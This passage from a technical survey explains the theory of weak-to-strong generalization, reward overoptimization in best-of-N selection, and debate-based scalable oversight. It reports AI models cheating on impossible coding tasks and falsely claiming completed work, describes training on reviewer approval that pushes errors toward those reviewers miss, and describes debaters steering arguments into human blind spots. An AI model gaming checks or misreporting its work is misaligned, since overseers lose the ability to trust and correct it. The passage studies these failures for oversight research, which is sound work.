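A student may not need special training if its labels are correct but noisy and the ratio is bounded. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) proves that in this case ordinary kernel ridge regression, a form of ridge regression that can use infinitely many features, is close to the best possible method. But if the supervisor is flawed, reweighting the inputs also changes which errors the student inherits.

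A developer can estimate the ratio from unlabelled inputs, but *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes the ratio is bounded or known exactly. The ratio's maximum is hard to estimate from samples. If one deployment input in 10,000 is of a kind that never occurs in training, a sample of 1,000 deployment inputs will contain none of that kind about 90% of the time.

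The density ratio also leaves out an earlier shift, between the data the supervisor learned from and the data it labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* tested this with ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions. Students did worse than their supervisors in 11 of the 19 cases.

### Mistakes with correctly labelled neighbours

Lang and colleagues give conditions that don't involve projection or squared loss. They first define which inputs count as neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same review. A student is robust at an input if it gives the same answer to all of that input's neighbours.

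Take all the inputs with one true label, such as positive reviews. Let G be those the supervisor labelled correctly and M those it mislabelled. The data satisfy *(c, q)-expansion* from G to M if, for every subset U that makes up more than a share q of G,

share of M that neighbours U > c × share of G that is in U

The theorem requires this only for subsets that the student class can produce, meaning the inputs in G on which some student is both right and robust. Suppose c is 0.8 and a student is right and robust on 90% of G. The neighbours of those reviews make up more than 72% of M, the mislabelled reviews. The student gives these neighbours the same answers, so it is right on more than 72% of M even though it never saw correct labels for those reviews.

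If α is the supervisor's error rate on these inputs, and the student is robust everywhere and doesn't disagree with the supervisor too often, Lang and colleagues prove that

student's error rate ≤ its rate of disagreement with the supervisor + α(1 − 3c/2)

Without expansion, the last term would be α. The paper also proves a version for students that give most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbours, which is a more realistic requirement.

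Expansion for the SentenceBERT student was measured on reviews that the "incredible or horrible" rule labeled. The bounds below use a slightly tighter formula, and the student's figures are the worst of five training runs.

| True label | Expansion c | Rule's error | Disagreement with rule | Upper bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

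The bound correctly predicted that the student would improve on the rule for negative reviews but not for positive ones, where it did slightly worse. A second theorem covers inputs that get no label, as long as enough of their neighbours get one. On reviews the rule didn't label, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, within the bounds of 37% and 33%. Reweighting can't help with such inputs because the density ratio is infinite, so the theorem relies on links between neighbours instead of overlap between training and deployment.

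Checking expansion is possible in principle, but it requires true labels and a way to generate neighbours. Lang and colleagues generated neighbours with a paraphrasing model and GPT-4. Checking every possible subset exactly is coNP-complete, so no efficient method is known. They instead trained students on many samples and took the lowest expansion they found, which might not be the true minimum.

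The condition fails when neighbours share errors. For example, a rater who overrates long answers will also overrate their paraphrases, which will be long too. A student can then copy the mistake and still be perfectly consistent. Xue and colleagues also object that this theory explains correction only when the student doesn't fit the wrong labels, so it leaves out benign overfitting.

### Easy and hard patterns in the same example

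Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, explain where useful links between examples could come from. They divide features into easy ones, which both models can use, and hard ones, which only the student can use. An example may have either kind or both. They assume that the supervisor ignores hard features and is much more accurate on examples with easy features than on the rest. The student learns the hard features from examples that have both kinds, and can then apply them to examples that have only hard ones, as with the dog's face and tail in the images of Oh and colleagues.

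For example, suppose a code reviewer can spot crude security flaws but not subtle ones. If programs with crude flaws often have subtle ones too, a student can learn from the reviewer's labels what subtle flaws look like. It can't learn this if subtle flaws occur only in programs that look clean, because the labels then contain no information about them.

Their theorem applies the expansion condition to correctly labelled examples with both patterns and mislabelled examples with only the hard one. Let ε₂ be the supervisor's error rate on hard-only examples and d the student's rate of disagreement with it there. On correctly labelled examples with both patterns, let m be the rate of disagreement and r the share on which the student isn't robust. Then

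student's error on hard-only examples ≤ d + ε₂ − 2cε₂(1 − m − r)

If ε₂ is 0.5, c is 0.8, d is 0.45, and m and r are both 0.05, the bound is 0.23, less than half the supervisor's error.

Both theories require the supervisor to be right on examples linked to its mistakes. Lang and colleagues leave open what the links are, but require the student to answer consistently across linked examples. Shin and colleagues add assumptions about features and where the supervisor fails, which makes their theory narrower but gives developers a way to look for suitable data. Their detection method classifies examples as hard-only if the supervisor has low confidence on them. Among the rest, it classifies those whose features most resemble the hard-only examples as having both patterns.

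They tested this on 19 language datasets, with a Qwen1.5 model of 0.5 billion parameters supervising a Llama 3 model of 8 billion. They varied the proportion of training examples that the method classified as having both patterns, and accuracy generally rose with that proportion. Students could do worse than their supervisors when there were too few such examples, but some approached the accuracy of students trained on true labels when there were enough. In simulations, most of the improvement came on hard-only examples, as the theory predicts.

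The detection method has no direct access to the patterns. If a supervisor were confidently wrong on hard-only examples, the assumption would be false and the detection method would fail, and neither problem would be visible in the labels.

### Choosing the highest score

Developers often train a student to score answers, then use its scores as a reward to pick the best of many answers or to train another model. This creates a problem even when the student's average error is low.

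Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely candidate answers. The reward correctly gives 999 of them a score of 5, but gives the last one 10 when it deserves 0. The mean squared error is 10²/1,000 = 0.1, yet choosing the highest-scoring candidate always selects the bad one. A reward that is about 0.32 too high on every candidate has the same mean squared error and never changes the choice. A bound on mean squared error therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

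Selection also changes the inputs. The bad answer goes from one in 1,000 candidates to every answer users see, so the density ratio is 1,000. The bound on deployment error still holds, but it is now 1,000 × 0.1 = 100, which equals the squared error on the bad answer. Selection favours inputs whose reward is too high, whereas ordinary changes in the inputs may be unrelated to the reward's errors.

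Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this problem for language models. Let ε² be the reward's mean squared error on the model's own answers. To compare the model with a better way of answering, they define a coverage coefficient C, which is the density ratio between the two, averaged over the better method's answers. For any selection method that uses only the model and this reward, there is a case in which it falls short of the better method by at least

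¼√(C × ε²)

With C = 1,000 and ε² = 0.1, this is 2.5 points.

The usual method, best-of-N, draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In the example above, the chance that the bad answer is among those drawn is 1% for 10 answers, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. A larger N also makes it more likely that a good answer is drawn, but Huang and colleagues prove that the possible loss from reward errors grows as √(N × ε²). In one of their tests on school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose and then fell as N increased.

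The alternative method chooses an answer at random, with a probability that depends on how far the answer's score exceeds a threshold. A setting β controls how cautious the method is. With many samples, the method would choose the bad answer in the example about 50% of the time for β = 0.01, 5% for β = 0.1 and 0.6% for β = 1. The method's guarantee matches the best possible rate up to a constant factor and doesn't get worse as N grows. However, the ideal β depends on C and ε, which the developer may not know. If the answer that scored 10 had deserved that score, the method would have chosen it no more often.

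Knowing that very large errors are rare would help. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) studies the average score of several evaluators. If that average has no overall bias, and large errors are at least as rare as in a bell curve with variance v, the best-scoring of K candidates is overrated on average by at most

√(2v × ln K)

For v = 0.1 and K = 1,000, the bound is about 1.2 points. The error in the example also has a variance of 0.1, but it satisfies the assumption only if v is about 7.2, which raises the bound to 10. Checking the assumption means looking for very rare errors, which is as difficult as finding the bad answer.

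Training a model on a reward has the same weakness. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the resulting loss using the reward's error on the answers people checked and a factor for how well those answers cover the ones that matter. This factor can be arbitrarily large even when the reward's error is bounded, so the paper focuses on choosing which answers to check.

### Errors that reviewers miss

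The conditions based on angles and student classes treat the supervisor's error as fixed before training. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives reasons to expect that error to change when AI agents do AI safety research. Much of this research lacks clear criteria for success, and human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Training agents on reviewers' approval then optimises their work to look right, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

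Review alone shifts the remaining errors toward those that reviewers tend to miss. Suppose an agent's work contains 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Of the 50 errors left, 45 are subtle. If the developer then trains the agent on the approved work, most of the mistakes it learns from will be ones that reviewers usually miss. Neither a low error rate on ordinary work nor an angle measured before training is still a reliable guide at that point.

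Bowkis and colleagues make their argument without running an experiment. They cite companies' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 29% of samples. These results show that models make such errors on hard tasks, but not that training moves errors to where reviewers miss them. Bowkis and colleagues are less worried about changes between training and deployment, because developers can keep training on deployment data. But that only helps if someone can label the data correctly. They also warn that nobody can directly measure how well training on easier tasks carries over to work that people can't evaluate.

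### Tolerating errors in unknown places

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes a protocol that doesn't require knowing which questions humans get wrong. It builds on debate, in which two AI systems argue about a claim and humans answer only the smaller questions the argument depends on. The protocol assumes that humans are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ.

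One debater, Alice, argues that the claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may choose any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. If the debate reaches a question in this set, Bob can replace the human's answer with any other. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice wins exactly when some argument for the claim still holds under every such set of changes. An argument that depends on a single rare question, like the one bad answer in 1,000, would therefore fail. The outcome doesn't depend on the size of an error or on its angle to anything the student can learn.

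The choice of μ matters a great deal. Suppose humans are wrong on 1% of the questions they normally receive. Trained debaters could steer every debate into that 1%, and the humans would then be wrong every time even though the assumption still held. If no question is more than B times as common in debates as in μ, humans are wrong on at most Bε of the questions in debates. With ε at 1% and B at 100, however, they could still be wrong on every question. Developers can observe which questions debates produce, but Irving points out that they may not know the natural distribution, and that the limit on human errors is an assumption under either distribution.

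In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could verify ε when many of the questions have no known correct answers. Dai also doubted that many useful claims would survive Bob's changes. Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether a computer program ever stops, and an oracle that always answers such questions correctly takes the human's place. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny share of all possible answers, so Bob can change all of them. Alice then loses unless she can prove the claim without the oracle.

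Irving replied that expert teams with more time can sometimes produce more accurate answers, which would give some information about ε if μ is known. This amounts to collecting clean labels, so it works only for questions that some group of people can answer. Irving also suggested raising ε until the protocol stops being useful for the task, then lowering it slightly. This finds the largest error rate at which the protocol is still useful, but people's actual error rate may be higher.
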